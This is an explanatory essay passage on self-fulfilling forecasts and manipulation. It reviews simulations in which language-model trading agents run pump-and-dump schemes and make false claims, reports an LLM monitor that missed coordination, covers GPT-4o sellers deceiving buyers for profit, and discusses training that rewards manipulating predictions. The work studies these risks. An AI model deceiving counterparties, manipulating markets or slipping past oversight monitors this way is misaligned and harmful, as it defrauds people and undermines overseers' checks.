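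The same digest covers *Social Media Noise and Stock Manipulation* (Cumming and Tran, 2025), a study of shares in more than 3,800 small US companies between 2010 and 2018. A 1% increase in the number of followers was associated with about 0.1% more profit for manipulators and 0.6% more trading. If the relationship were causal and held over a wide range, doubling the followers would add only about 7% to a manipulator's profit.

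The kind of followers a trader has may matter more than their number. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) considers an audience of trading programs built on language models. Similar programs are likely to respond to a post in similar ways, so one fabricated post can lead many of them to trade in the same direction. The attacker in this study only posts, and the programs place genuine orders with their own money, which makes the scheme harder to recognise as manipulation. The study's simulation leaves out the effect of those orders on the price, so it gives no estimate of b. In the small model, if a more uniform audience raised b from 0.5 to 0.9, an attacker who also held the share would make roughly four times the profit.

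## Markets of language models that trade and send messages

In Byrd's experiment, a trading program chose the tone of each post and a language model only wrote the text. A language model can also control both the trades and the messages. It can read the order book and other traders' messages as text, then decide what to buy or sell and what to write. Researchers have begun to fill simulated markets with such traders.

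These models act on a written prompt, a record of earlier rounds and whatever they learned in training, rather than learning to trade by trial and error. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that they follow their instructions even when this loses them money, and that they don't pursue profit unless the prompt tells them to. So if a model manipulates a market when its prompt tells it to, the experiment shows that the model can manipulate, not that a reward for profit would lead it to. Three of the simulations below write the manipulation into the prompt, either as an order or as part of a role. Only the last gives the model a profit goal without telling it to manipulate.

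### Two influencers and a five-round bubble

Lopez-Lira's market collects all the traders' orders and matches them at the end of each round, because language models are too slow to trade continuously. Each model returns its estimate of the share's value, its prediction of the next price, its orders and its reasons. In the run on manipulation, the models could also post messages, giving a separate reason for each.

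Nine models traded for five rounds. Lopez-Lira told two "influencers" to attempt manipulation through their messages. The other seven were four "herd followers" susceptible to social influence, two value investors and one contrarian. The share started at $28. This was also its real value, because at 5% interest a permanent dividend of $1.40 a round is worth 1.40/0.05 = $28.

The influencers posted that $28 seemed too low. The followers repeated this and bought, and by round 2 the price had reached $30.80, 10% above the real value. The influencers then posted that the share was overvalued, the followers reversed their view, and the price fell back. One influencer explained that it wanted others to "perceive the stock as overvalued, encouraging selling and driving the price down".

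The message sent with this explanation was accurate, since $30.80 was above the share's value. Only the earlier claim that $28 was too low was false. A rule against false statements would have prohibited the talk that pushed the price up but not the talk that brought it down.

One follower wrote in round 1 that it wanted to "reinforce the bullish sentiment" and so encourage more buying. Its role was to follow others, not to sway them. The role may have suggested this aim, but the prompt did not order it. A follower that has already bought gains when others buy. But the remark is one sentence from one run, and the model may have been imitating the influencers.

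Lopez-Lira presents no matching run without messages, so we can't tell how much of the $2.80 rise came from the posts. The followers may have bought because the price was already rising. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models in a simulated asset market form "heavily extrapolative" beliefs, expecting recent price changes to continue, and trade closely in line with those beliefs.

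Moving a price also doesn't guarantee a profit. The traders Lopez-Lira names as profiting were the value investors, who sold at the peak. Lopez-Lira suggests that the stated reasons could serve as an audit trail for detecting manipulation. That may be optimistic, because these influencers had been prompted to manipulate and so had no reason to hide it.

### How many manipulators it takes

In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of manipulators in simulated societies of 100 to 2,000 members, who trade three assets over 30 days and pass messages along a social network. The manipulators run a pump and dump on a fixed schedule, buying one asset on days 0 to 4, promoting it on days 5 to 14 and selling it on days 15 to 22. A run counts as a collapse if, on any one day, harmful messages have spread widely and either the price is far from normal or trading has become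 very difficult.

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of society size and harmful share twelve times. The table gives their estimate of the point at which half the runs collapse.

| Members | Harmful share | Harmful members |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger societies collapsed at a smaller share of manipulators, although they needed more manipulators in total. In runs below the collapse point, doubling the size of the society with the same number of manipulators cut the severity of the disruption by almost half, while doubling the number of manipulators in a society of the same size roughly tripled it. This helps explain why a society twice as large needs more manipulators to collapse, but not twice as many. The estimates for the two largest societies are the least certain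 because they lie at the top of the range of shares that the researchers tested.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of messages from the effect of prices. In one variant, members saw prices from a parallel market without manipulation, while their own trades still determined the outcome. The collapse point hardly changed, staying at 4.29% in societies of 300 and falling from 2.75% to 2.67% in societies of 1,000. In another variant, harmful messages could travel only one step through the network, and the collapse rate never reached 50%. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the collapse point by 1.7 percentage points, but making members follow social information more closely had no clear effect.

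This result follows partly from how a collapse is defined. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the spread of messages and ignored prices and trading conditions, they got the same collapse points. Their measure therefore mostly tracks how far messages travel, so it will fall when messages can't travel. That makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that messages cause most of the damage and that reach matters more than persuasiveness.

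The study provides even less evidence about language models, because at most ten of the 2,000 members were language models (DeepSeek V3.2), and these returned numbers for a post's tone and intensity instead of writing the post. The rest followed fixed rules. In a comparison with half as many runs per setting, the collapse point without language models was 4.75% at 100 members and 3.0% at 1,000, compared with 5.0% and 3.0% with them. Replacing DeepSeek with five other models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, also did not change the pattern, as one would expect when so few members are language models.

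The researchers told each harmful model in its prompt that it was "a harmful pump-and-dump strategist", so they chose both the deception and the number of deceivers. Their results concern how much damage a given group of manipulators can do, not whether traders have a reason to join it.

### A scheme made of ordinary requests

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used language models for every trader. Ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, traded on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange in eight runs of 72 simulated hours each. They could trade Bitcoin and two other established currencies at historical prices, which their orders did not affect. They could also create new tokens, whose prices depended on the agents' trading. Each agent had a role, such as whale (a trader with a large fortune), promoter, market maker or retail trader.

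In four of the runs, a language model applied a "wallet policy" to the agents' financial requests, allowing, flagging or blocking each one before it reached the exchange. A flag left a warning in the record but didn't stop the request. The reviewing model saw the proposed action and a few of the agent's own recent messages, but not the agent's role, its private inbox or what other agents had written.

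The following table traces a token called MOON through one of these runs.

| Hour | What the agents did | Verdict | MOON held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whale creates MOON and privately asks the promoter to describe it in terms of "community momentum" | Flag | Whale: 35.0 million |
| 2 | The promoter buys, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise with "limited downside", and privately plans to sell in hour 5 | Flag | Promoter: 0.95 million |
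| 2 | A retail trader buys, citing the promoter's analysis | Allow | Retail trader: 1.77 million |
| 3 | The whale and the promoter try to sell, and tell others that they have sold | Block | Both unchanged |
| 3 | The retail trader reacts by selling half | Flag | Retail trader: 0.89 million |
| 49–52 | The whale tries four more times to sell | Block | Whale: unchanged |
| 53 | The whale tries again | Flag | Whale: 0 |

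Creating a token, buying some, recommending it and selling it are all ordinary on such an exchange. They formed a pump and dump because the whale held over 70% of the supply and the promoter publicly predicted a large rise while privately planning to sell. The promoter's forecast looks deceptive only to someone who has also read the private message. The reviewer of the retail trader's purchase could not see the plan to sell, and it allowed the purchase without a warning.

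Across the four runs, the policy labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266. It blocked 46% of the requests it labelled as pump and dump, 11% of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation and none of the 41 it labelled as spoofing. The same reviewer supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so these rates don't measure accuracy. The difference is still plausible, since a creator's attempt to sell a token can look suspicious on its own, but coordination shows up only when someone compares several agents' messages and trades.

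The full record does not clearly show who lost money on MOON. After selling half its tokens, the retail trader had about $9,130 in cash, more than the $8,990 it had before buying. The whale's cash fell by $15,000 in the hour of the launch and rose by about $17,000 in the hour its holding disappeared. Other trades in the same hours may explain some of these changes, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have found a victim.

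The scheme came from the prompts. Li and colleagues told the whale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract retail buyers and plan an exit, and they gave MOON as an example. They also made the retail traders inclined to trust confident social signals. The models chose the timing, the wording and the specific claims, including the false reports of completed sales. The assigned roles encouraged such claims, even where no instruction specified them.

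The runs without the wallet policy come closest to a test of incentives. In the market where established currencies were rising, the whale's portfolio grew by an average of 46.6% without the policy and 6.8% with it. The policy may have made manipulation less profitable, but each average comes from only two runs, and agents' performance rankings were almost unrelated between repeated runs under the same conditions. The prompts also didn't include the policy's verdicts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a model would stop manipulating after learning that it is no longer profitable.

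The agents' behaviour did change with the market. In both policy runs with falling prices, the policy flagged or blocked about half or more of requests in the early hours and about a fifth in the late ones, as agents turned to collecting trading fees. This shift may not have been strategic, because the simulation required every agent to make at least one financial request an hour and suggested fee collection as a fallback.

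### Sellers with only a profit goal

In *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, Li and colleagues distinguish their work from a study by Byrd (2025) in which a reinforcement-learning trader uses a language model to influence other traders. That design, which the experiment in the previous section also used, can show what a reward for profit teaches the trader, but not whether a language model would join a scheme that nobody asked for.

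*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. In its online marketplace, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, trade products for ten rounds. The prompt gives each seller the "sole objective" of maximising its total profit. Sellers choose both a product's true quality and the quality they advertise, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. The price depends on the advertised quality, so overstating the quality directly raises the price.

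| True quality | Advertised quality | Price | Production cost | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $8 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $3 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $8 | $2 | $6 | −$4 |

A seller has $18 to spend on production each round. It can make $16 by selling four high-quality products honestly, or $54 by selling nine low-quality products as high quality.

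In markets where only buyers' ratings discouraged lying, sellers made an average of 45.8 false sales per run, about 13% of all sales. Nobody had told them to deceive, but the prompt made deception easy to find by stating that sellers could advertise any quality regardless of the product and by listing the profit from passing off low quality as high. The exact amount of deception is unclear, because Lei and colleagues elsewhere report 131.6 falsely advertised products per run for a market with ratings only and do not explain the difference.

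The sellers passed up a lot of money by not lying more. Buyers could afford up to 70 products per round at $8 apiece, so if they had kept buying, ten sellers who always lied could have made about $4,200 per run. The sellers made $1,234. They may have been honest partly out of caution, because the prompt stated that buyers had limited budgets and that good ratings might attract more of them. Every product sold, whatever its seller's ratings. GPT-4o's earlier training may also have mattered, since developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers. A program that learned only from profits in this marketplace would probably have lied much more.

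In a second version of the market, Lei and colleagues let sellers attach a "truth warrant" to a claim of high quality, putting $8 at risk. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the warrant and collect the $8. If p is the chance of a challenge, a false claim with a warrant earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when p exceeds one quarter. False sales fell to 14.0 per run, about 3% of the total, and the sellers' combined profit rose to $1,625.

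This comparison gives the most direct evidence about incentives in these language-model markets, because the sellers kept the same goal while the payoff from lying changed. But the payoffs don't fully explain the result. Warrants were optional and products without them still sold, so a seller could have kept making $6 from each lie by leaving the warrant off. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller would have done so. The added rules also described false advertising as misleading, which the basic rules did not, and GPT-4o may have responded to that wording more than to the money.

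In a further experiment, the researchers opened a message channel between sellers and began each run with a post about rising fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week. With ratings only, false sales averaged between 7 and 10 per run, far fewer than the 45.8 in the original market. This drop may seem surprising for sellers under financial pressure, but the runs also added a message channel, so they can't show which change reduced the lying. Runs with the channel but no bad news would help to separate the two effects.

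Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their intentions, and every seller said it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. These answers are weaker evidence than the sales. The question offered only two options, one of which gave maximising profit as the reason for switching. In another question, the researchers told sellers that they had earned bad reviews through "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not they had, and then asked if they would like to start again with a clean record.

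The sellers made false claims about products whose quality they had already chosen, so buyers could not make those claims true by believing them. But if enough traders believe a message that predicts a share price, their trades can push the price to that level. A direct test would give a language model a profit goal, a trading account and a message channel, without mentioning manipulation, and vary only whether it owns the share it writes about. If owners praised the share more than non-owners with the same information, the difference would come from the incentive that ownership creates.

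## People who speak and act on the same quantity

Readers often know or suspect that someone who praises a share also owns it, so they can discount the praise. The follower in Byrd's market never learned to do this. Economists have worked out how much discounting protects an audience. They also have data on people who forecast things they partly control, such as company profits and interest rates.

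### What an interested speaker can credibly say

Economists use *cheap talk* for statements that don't themselves change the speaker's payoff and that listeners can't check before they act. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can convey some, but not all, of what a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision knows.

Suppose an analyst knows how much a share will rise by Friday. Readers know only that the rise will be between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely, and they want to estimate it accurately. The analyst wants them to believe it is $1 more than it is, perhaps because slightly hopeful readers trade more.

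The analyst can't credibly give exact figures. If readers took them at face value, the analyst would add $1 to each. Readers would learn to subtract $1, so the analyst would add $2, and so on. But suppose the analyst uses two vague categories, "small" for a rise below $3 and "large" for anything above. Readers then estimate the middle of the range they hear, which is $1.50 for "small" and $6.50 for "large". If the true rise is $2, the analyst would like them to believe $3. "Small" leaves them $1.50 short of that and "large" takes them $3.50 past it, so the analyst truthfully says "small". At exactly $3, the analyst would like them to believe $4, which is equally far from both estimates. Below $3, the analyst has no reason to exaggerate, because saying "large" would overshoot by more than "small" falls short.

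How much readers learn depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. If the analyst wants to add only $0.50, three categories can work. If the analyst wants to add $2.50 or more, no set of categories can work, and readers learn nothing. In the general model, too, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.

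A shareholder about to sell has a more extreme interest than this analyst, because the seller wants the highest possible price whatever the truth is. The seller would always use whichever word raised the price most, and readers who understood this would ignore it. The share program is in the same position when it holds 1,000 shares, so its commentary could mislead only readers who didn't know about its holdings or didn't consider them.

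People may still exaggerate when their audience knows their interest in doing so. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) describes a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors know exactly why a manager would inflate a report and adjust for the inflation perfectly. The manager still has to inflate the report, despite some drawbacks, because investors would subtract the usual amount from an honest report too, making the company look worse than it is.

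### Why a liar can pass for someone who was mistaken

Audiences are usually less certain about a speaker's motives. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1989) models company insiders and market gurus who have private information about an asset, make announcements about it and trade it. The public doesn't know whether a given adviser is honest or opportunistic, and revises its opinion after seeing how each announcement turned out. Unlike in an earlier model by Joel Sobel, the speaker's information is imperfect, which changes how well reputation works.

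In a simplified case, a share will be worth either $110 or $90 on Friday, with equal chances, so it now trades at $100. An adviser privately learns which value is more likely, and this information is right 80% of the time. An honest adviser repeats it, while an opportunist announces the opposite and trades against anyone who believes the announcement. Readers of the announcement think there is a 90% chance that this adviser is honest.

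The adviser is in fact an opportunist who learns that the share will probably fall and announces that it will rise. Readers put the chance of a rise at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the price goes to $104.80. The opportunist sells, and on Friday the share is worth $90.

Readers now know the announcement was wrong, but honest advisers are wrong 20% of the time too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this one is honest is

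(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

So the next false announcement still raises the price, by $2.31. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse information.

| Accuracy of the adviser's information | Price rise from a false claim | Belief in the adviser's honesty after it fails | Price rise from the next false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.00 | 0% | None |
| 80% | $4.80 | 69% | $2.31 |
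| 60% | $1.60 | 86% | $1.43 |

If an adviser has perfect information, one failed prediction proves that they lied. When their information is poor, each lie moves the price less but barely damages their credibility. If that information is right 60% of the time, readers would still think the adviser more likely honest than not after five wrong calls in a row.

An opportunist can also rebuild trust by sometimes telling the truth. In the 80% case, one correct prediction raises readers' trust from 69% back to 90%. With a long record, readers would eventually catch someone who lied often, but an adviser who lied one time in ten would be wrong 26% of the time instead of 20%. To detect that difference at two standard errors, readers would need more than 200 predictions, or about four years of weekly ones.

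Bénabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". They suggest that restricting trading by insiders may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. In the example, the opportunist gains from the false announcement only by trading on it.

Reputation also doesn't restrain speakers who can drop their accounts after each scheme, because their next audience won't recognise them. ESMA's *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), a report by the European Union's securities regulator, describes "ramp-and-dump" schemes, a form of pump and dump in thinly traded shares. The organisers advertise fake investment groups on social media and move recruits into private chats. US complaints linked to this kind of fraud rose by 300% in 2025.

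Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *Reputational cheap talk* that even a speaker with nothing to trade may hold information back to look accurate. Suppose everyone thinks a share has an 80% chance of rising, and an expert then receives information, right 70% of the time, that it will fall. A rise is still 63% likely. If the audience judges the expert only on whether the call was right, the expert does best to predict a rise, and the audience never learns about the warning. Under a proper scoring rule, the expert would do best to publish 63%.

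### Company forecasts that are hard to check

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication assume either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie. Company forecasts fall between these two cases. A 1995 US law protects managers who make forecasts in good faith, and its opponents called it a "license to lie". But investors can later compare each forecast with audited earnings, and a manager who knowingly publishes a false one can face criminal penalties.

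Rogers and Stocken tested whether managers slant their forecasts more when investors would find it harder to notice. They collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share from 600 US companies, issued between 1996 and 2000, on average about six months before the financial year ended. They measured how far each forecast exceeded the earnings the company later reported, as a fraction of the company's share price. They also built an index of how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among outside analysts.

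Companies in financial trouble have a reason to sound optimistic, because good prospects may persuade investors to keep the current managers. Companies in industries with a few dominant firms have a reason to sound pessimistic, because high expected profits attract competitors. Where earnings were hard to predict, forecasts from the first group were more optimistic and forecasts from the second were more pessimistic.

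A general tendency to overestimate earnings can't explain both patterns. The first alone would be weaker evidence, since troubled companies with unpredictable earnings may simply have more large, unexpected losses. Bénabou and Laroque's argument implies that people slant their claims more when an honest mistake is a plausible excuse, and the two patterns together come close to matching this.

Investors discounted only some of this bias. When a forecast was above what analysts expected, the share price rose less if the company's circumstances suggested exaggeration. The adjustment seems to have been about right, because later returns showed no further correction. When a forecast was below what analysts expected, investors at first took it at face value, although those forecasts were predictably biased too, and prices corrected only later. Investors seem to have watched for managers overstating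 their company's prospects but overlooked the reasons managers might have to understate them.

### Adjusting earnings to match the forecast

Coinbase's chief executive settled those bets in seconds by reciting the listed words on the company's earnings call. Managers can also change the earnings themselves, though this takes more effort. Reported profit includes *accruals*, which are adjustments for income and expenses whose cash is received or paid at another time. Managers have some discretion over these, such as how much to set aside for customers who may not pay. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, distinguishes such accounting choices from changes to the business itself, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward.

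Kasznik (1999) studied managers who had published forecasts of their own annual earnings. He expected them to move reported earnings toward the forecast, from above or below, because they feared lawsuits and losing a reputation for accuracy. He also expected them to adjust earnings more when a forecast error would hurt them more, and an error probably hurts more when the forecast was too high.

Researchers can't directly see which accruals managers chose in order to meet a target, so they estimate what a company's accruals would normally be, usually from other companies in the same industry and year, and call the remainder abnormal. Kasznik found that companies whose earnings came in below their own forecasts had positive abnormal accruals, which apparently reduced the shortfall.

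Disappointing sales could produce some of the same pattern innocently. A company that sells less than it planned ends the year with unsold goods. It has paid for them but doesn't yet count them as an expense, so its accruals rise just as its earnings fall short.

Later work has not found that forecasting makes companies adjust their earnings more overall. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) compared companies that published quarterly forecasts with similar companies that published none. The forecasters had smaller abnormal accruals, and regular forecasters had smaller ones than occasional forecasters. Companies that issued only annual forecasts, the kind Kasznik studied, showed no difference from similar companies without forecasts.

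These results don't contradict Kasznik's. He asked whether companies that publish forecasts adjust their earnings towards the forecast, while Call and colleagues asked whether those companies adjust their earnings more than other companies do. Companies that publish no forecast still have a target to hit, because outside analysts forecast their earnings.

Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, measured how strongly those outside forecasts affect earnings. When two brokerage firms merge and both have an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm often dismisses one of them. Some analysts are consistently more optimistic than others, so a dismissal can shift the average forecast for reasons unrelated to the company. Across 27 mergers between 1990 and 2020, a one-standard-deviation shift in the average forecast moved reported earnings by 1.04 standard deviations in the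 same direction, and the whole response came from accruals.

That is close to the extreme case in which any forecast comes true. Shore calls the effect "strikingly large", and it presumably holds only for modest shifts, since accountants cannot double a company's profits to match an optimistic forecast. But Shore's design can separate the effect of a forecast from what the forecaster already knew, which Kasznik's could not. Kasznik used managers' own forecasts, which reflect what they know about the coming year, while an analyst's dismissal in a merger gives no information about that year.

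A small formula, only an illustration, shows what a reputation for accuracy rewards. Let x be what earnings would be without adjustment, F the forecast, and k the importance of accuracy relative to the cost of adjusting. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the manager does best to report

(x + kF) / (1 + k)

With x at $0.90, F at $1.00 and k at 1, the manager reports $0.95, which cuts the forecast error from 10 cents to 5. A manager who cares more about accuracy has a larger k and therefore a better forecasting record, but is no better at predicting.

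The same concern discourages false forecasts, because a manager who expects $0.90 and announces $1.00 risks a visible miss. But the manager can close half the gap by adjusting the accounts, so a false forecast damages the manager's credibility less than it would if the manager could only speak. Reputation therefore does less to keep forecasters honest when they can easily change the outcome.

When adjusting the outcome becomes harder, people may go back to influencing the forecast. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, managers of US companies relied less on accruals that raise earnings and more on guidance, which can bring analysts' forecasts to a level the company can reach. Some companies stopped giving quarterly forecasts instead. The finance chief of the clothing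 company Hanesbrands said it didn't want to worry each quarter about being "a penny long or a penny short".

### Central banks that forecast their own interest rates

A central bank has even more control over what it forecasts. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand began publishing forecasts of interest rates in 1997, and Norway's Norges Bank followed in 2005. Mirkov and Natvik (2016), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, asked whether these forecasts influenced the rates the banks later set, and found that the forecasts help explain those rates.

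Their 2013 working paper gives the details. It assumes that a bank wants to set the rate the economy calls for, avoid large changes from the previous quarter, and stay close to its earlier forecast. The best rate is then a weighted average:

rate = (target + φ × last rate + κ × forecast) / (1 + φ + κ)

This has the same form as the formula for earnings, with κ in place of k. Mirkov and Natvik estimated the target from measures such as expected inflation and the gap between the economy's output and its sustainable level. They tried three versions of the rule for each bank, one of which also included the rate expected next quarter. The data covered about 51 quarters in New Zealand, from 1999 to 2011, and 25 in Norway, from 2005 to 2011. They used only the part of each forecast that could not be predicted from the previous rate, to avoid counting the same information twice.

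Their estimates imply that the previous quarter's forecast had a weight, κ, of between 22% and 34%. If a bank's forecast was one percentage point higher than the previous rate would suggest, the bank later set the rate about a quarter to a third of a point higher than it otherwise would have. In the third quarter of 2008, for example, one version of the rule gave a Norwegian rate of 5.5%, but Norges Bank set the rate at 5.75%, as it had forecast in June. Two of the six estimates of κ are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

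The same institution makes the forecast and sets the rate, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast affected the decision. Norges Bank may have kept to 5.75% because it had published that number, or it may have published the number because it already knew what it would do. In Biggs's terms, the question is whether the bank would have set a different rate if it had published a different forecast. Nobody has an experiment like Shore's to answer this, because no merger changes a central bank's forecast at random.

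Mirkov and Natvik tried to address this problem in several ways. They simulated economies in which the central bank barely cared about its forecasts, and their method did not falsely indicate that the bank cared. They also compared past forecasts with each bank's published estimate of the rate for the current quarter, which should include everything the bank has learned since. If past forecasts still helped predict the rate after accounting for this estimate, that would suggest the bank felt bound by them. The results were weak, and one of the four coefficients had the wrong sign. But this test may be too strict, because the current estimate will already reflect any intention to keep to the earlier forecast.

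Another possibility is that the banks were trying not to surprise financial markets. Before Norges Bank published any forecasts, market expectations had no detectable effect on its decisions, which counts against this explanation. With only 23 quarters of data, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Forecasts from two or more quarters earlier mostly added nothing. In *Should we believe central banks' interest rate forecasts?*, the consultancy Capital Economics likewise considers central banks' own rate forecasts very unreliable beyond three to six months.

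### When people want a forecast to come true

A central bank may publish a path for its interest rate because it wants to be bound by it. In a slump, the bank wants businesses to borrow, and the interest on a long loan depends on what lenders expect short-term rates to be over the next few years. So the bank publishes a path of low rates. Once the economy recovers, it may prefer to raise rates early. If lenders expect that, the published path won't make loans cheaper. Lenders can believe the bank if breaking its word would hurt it, and Mirkov and Natvik describe a published path as a possible "commitment device".

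The bank's statement comes true because the bank acts on it. Everyone knows this, whereas the depositors in Merton's parable don't realize that their own withdrawals cause the failure they fear. The public also benefits because people can rely on the bank's promise when they borrow and invest.

However, there is little evidence that central banks bind themselves in this useful way. A promise meant to make long loans cheaper has to hold for a year or more, but the forecasts seem to have influenced decisions only one quarter ahead.

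Keeping to a published interest rate forecast also has a drawback, because the central bank then responds less when conditions change. In one of the Norwegian estimates, a one-point increase in the rate that economic conditions warrant raises the actual rate by 0.32 points in the same quarter. The increase would be 0.43 points if the bank gave its forecast no weight and the rest of the rule stayed the same. Norges Bank publishes its forecast with uncertainty bands to make clear that the plan depends on events. Mirkov and Natvik leave open whether keeping to forecasts does more good than harm.

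Company earnings differ from interest rates because investors use them to find out how the business did. A manager who shifts five cents of profit from next year to this one makes the forecast more accurate but the earnings less informative. Shore found signs that investors regard this as harmful. Among larger companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in the average forecast that was unrelated to the business lowered monthly share returns by about 1.8 percentage points, although the result is significant only at the 10% level. A central bank that keeps to its interest-rate path doesn't hide this kind of information, because the rate is a decision and doesn't measure the bank's performance. A manager who meets a sales forecast by finding more customers doesn't hide it either, and the forecast may even have helped by giving the staff a target.

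## Recommenders and chatbots trained on users' reactions

A recommender system, the program that chooses what each user of a news site or video app sees, predicts which article a reader is most likely to click and puts it at the top of a list. The click is the target quantity, and the list is a forecast of it. The list is also a speech channel, because readers take a high position as a sign that an article is worth reading, and an action channel, because they can't click on an article that isn't on the screen. A company manager uses separate documents for the two channels, publishing a forecast in one and adjusting the accounts in another.

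A recommender's effects on its users can last beyond a single click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Making users more predictable is an example of what they named *auto-induced distributional shift*. This kind of shift can change who uses the system. A site full of inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, and if the moderates' clicks were harder to predict, the site's accuracy rises when they leave. The shift can also change what people like or believe. For example, people who have seen a false story once tend to find it more credible afterwards.

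These changes can be welcome. For example, a system that warns drivers of likely collisions is meant to make them brake, so that the collisions it predicts don't happen.

### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would teach the system that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. For example, a recommender might score better if its least predictable users left, but a training method based only on the current click hides this incentive.

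A recommender that doesn't drive anyone away may simply not have learned how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", problems so simple that a program should exploit any incentive its training reveals. In the one for supervised learning, the program repeatedly predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Call its predictions p₁ and p₂. Its loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared error:

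(y₁ − p₁)² + (y₂ − p₂)²

Each y₂ is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 1. y₁ is also random and centred on zero while a hidden switch is on, and is exactly zero while the switch is off. The best prediction for both is always zero, but whenever p₂ is above 0.5, the switch is off at the next step.

Suppose y₁ also has a variance of 1 while the switch is on. A program that predicts zero for both numbers has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2. If it instead sets p₂ just above 0.5, its average loss on y₂ rises to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but y₁ is now always zero and adds no loss. The program therefore lowers its total loss from 2 to about 1.25 by deliberately predicting y₂ badly.

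Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick. After each step, it moves each prediction slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error just made, so the errors on y₂ move p₂ back towards zero. The benefit of a high p₂ comes one step later, as a smaller error on y₁, but the algorithm uses that error only to adjust p₁ and doesn't link it to the earlier p₂. Refitting the share program to past results leaves out the same link, so it leads to the stable forecast rather than the optimal one.

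*Population-based training* does find it. Developers use this method to choose training settings, such as how far each adjustment moves a prediction. It trains many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, which inherit both predictions and settings, and then varies the settings at random. If a few high values of y₂ happen to push one program's p₂ above 0.5, that program's y₁ becomes easy to predict, its loss falls below the others', and the procedure copies it. The procedure needs no information about the switch because it only compares scores after the switch has had its effect.

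Programs trained by gradient descent alone passed the test, while programs in large populations often failed it. The loss function was the same throughout. Failures were more common in larger populations, which contain more outliers to copy, and when the procedure copied programs at shorter intervals. A company that runs several versions of its news feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is selecting in a similar way, even if each version learns only from the current click.

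In another unit test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next step. A program that learns only from its current reward should therefore defect, but many programs again learned to cooperate under population-based training, even when the procedure copied programs after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

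That correlation can mislead a program that trains alone. Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Since the program usually repeats its last move, it mostly compares the −0.5 for repeated defection with the 0 for repeated cooperation. Krueger and colleagues got this result only by starting the program with an invented memory of defecting and a fixed opening state, and without such a start it always learned to defect.

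### Moving the programs between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, puts each program in its own copy of the environment and moves every program to the next copy after each step. A program that sets p₂ above 0.5 still incurs the loss from its bad prediction, but the next program to arrive gets the easy y₁. Selection then favours the newcomer, so the manipulation no longer spreads. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where programs in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

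The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts an article at the top. The user's interest in the top article's type always rises, and their loyalty to the site changes depending on how much they liked that article. The simulation therefore has drift built in, and the researchers tested whether the training method would increase it.

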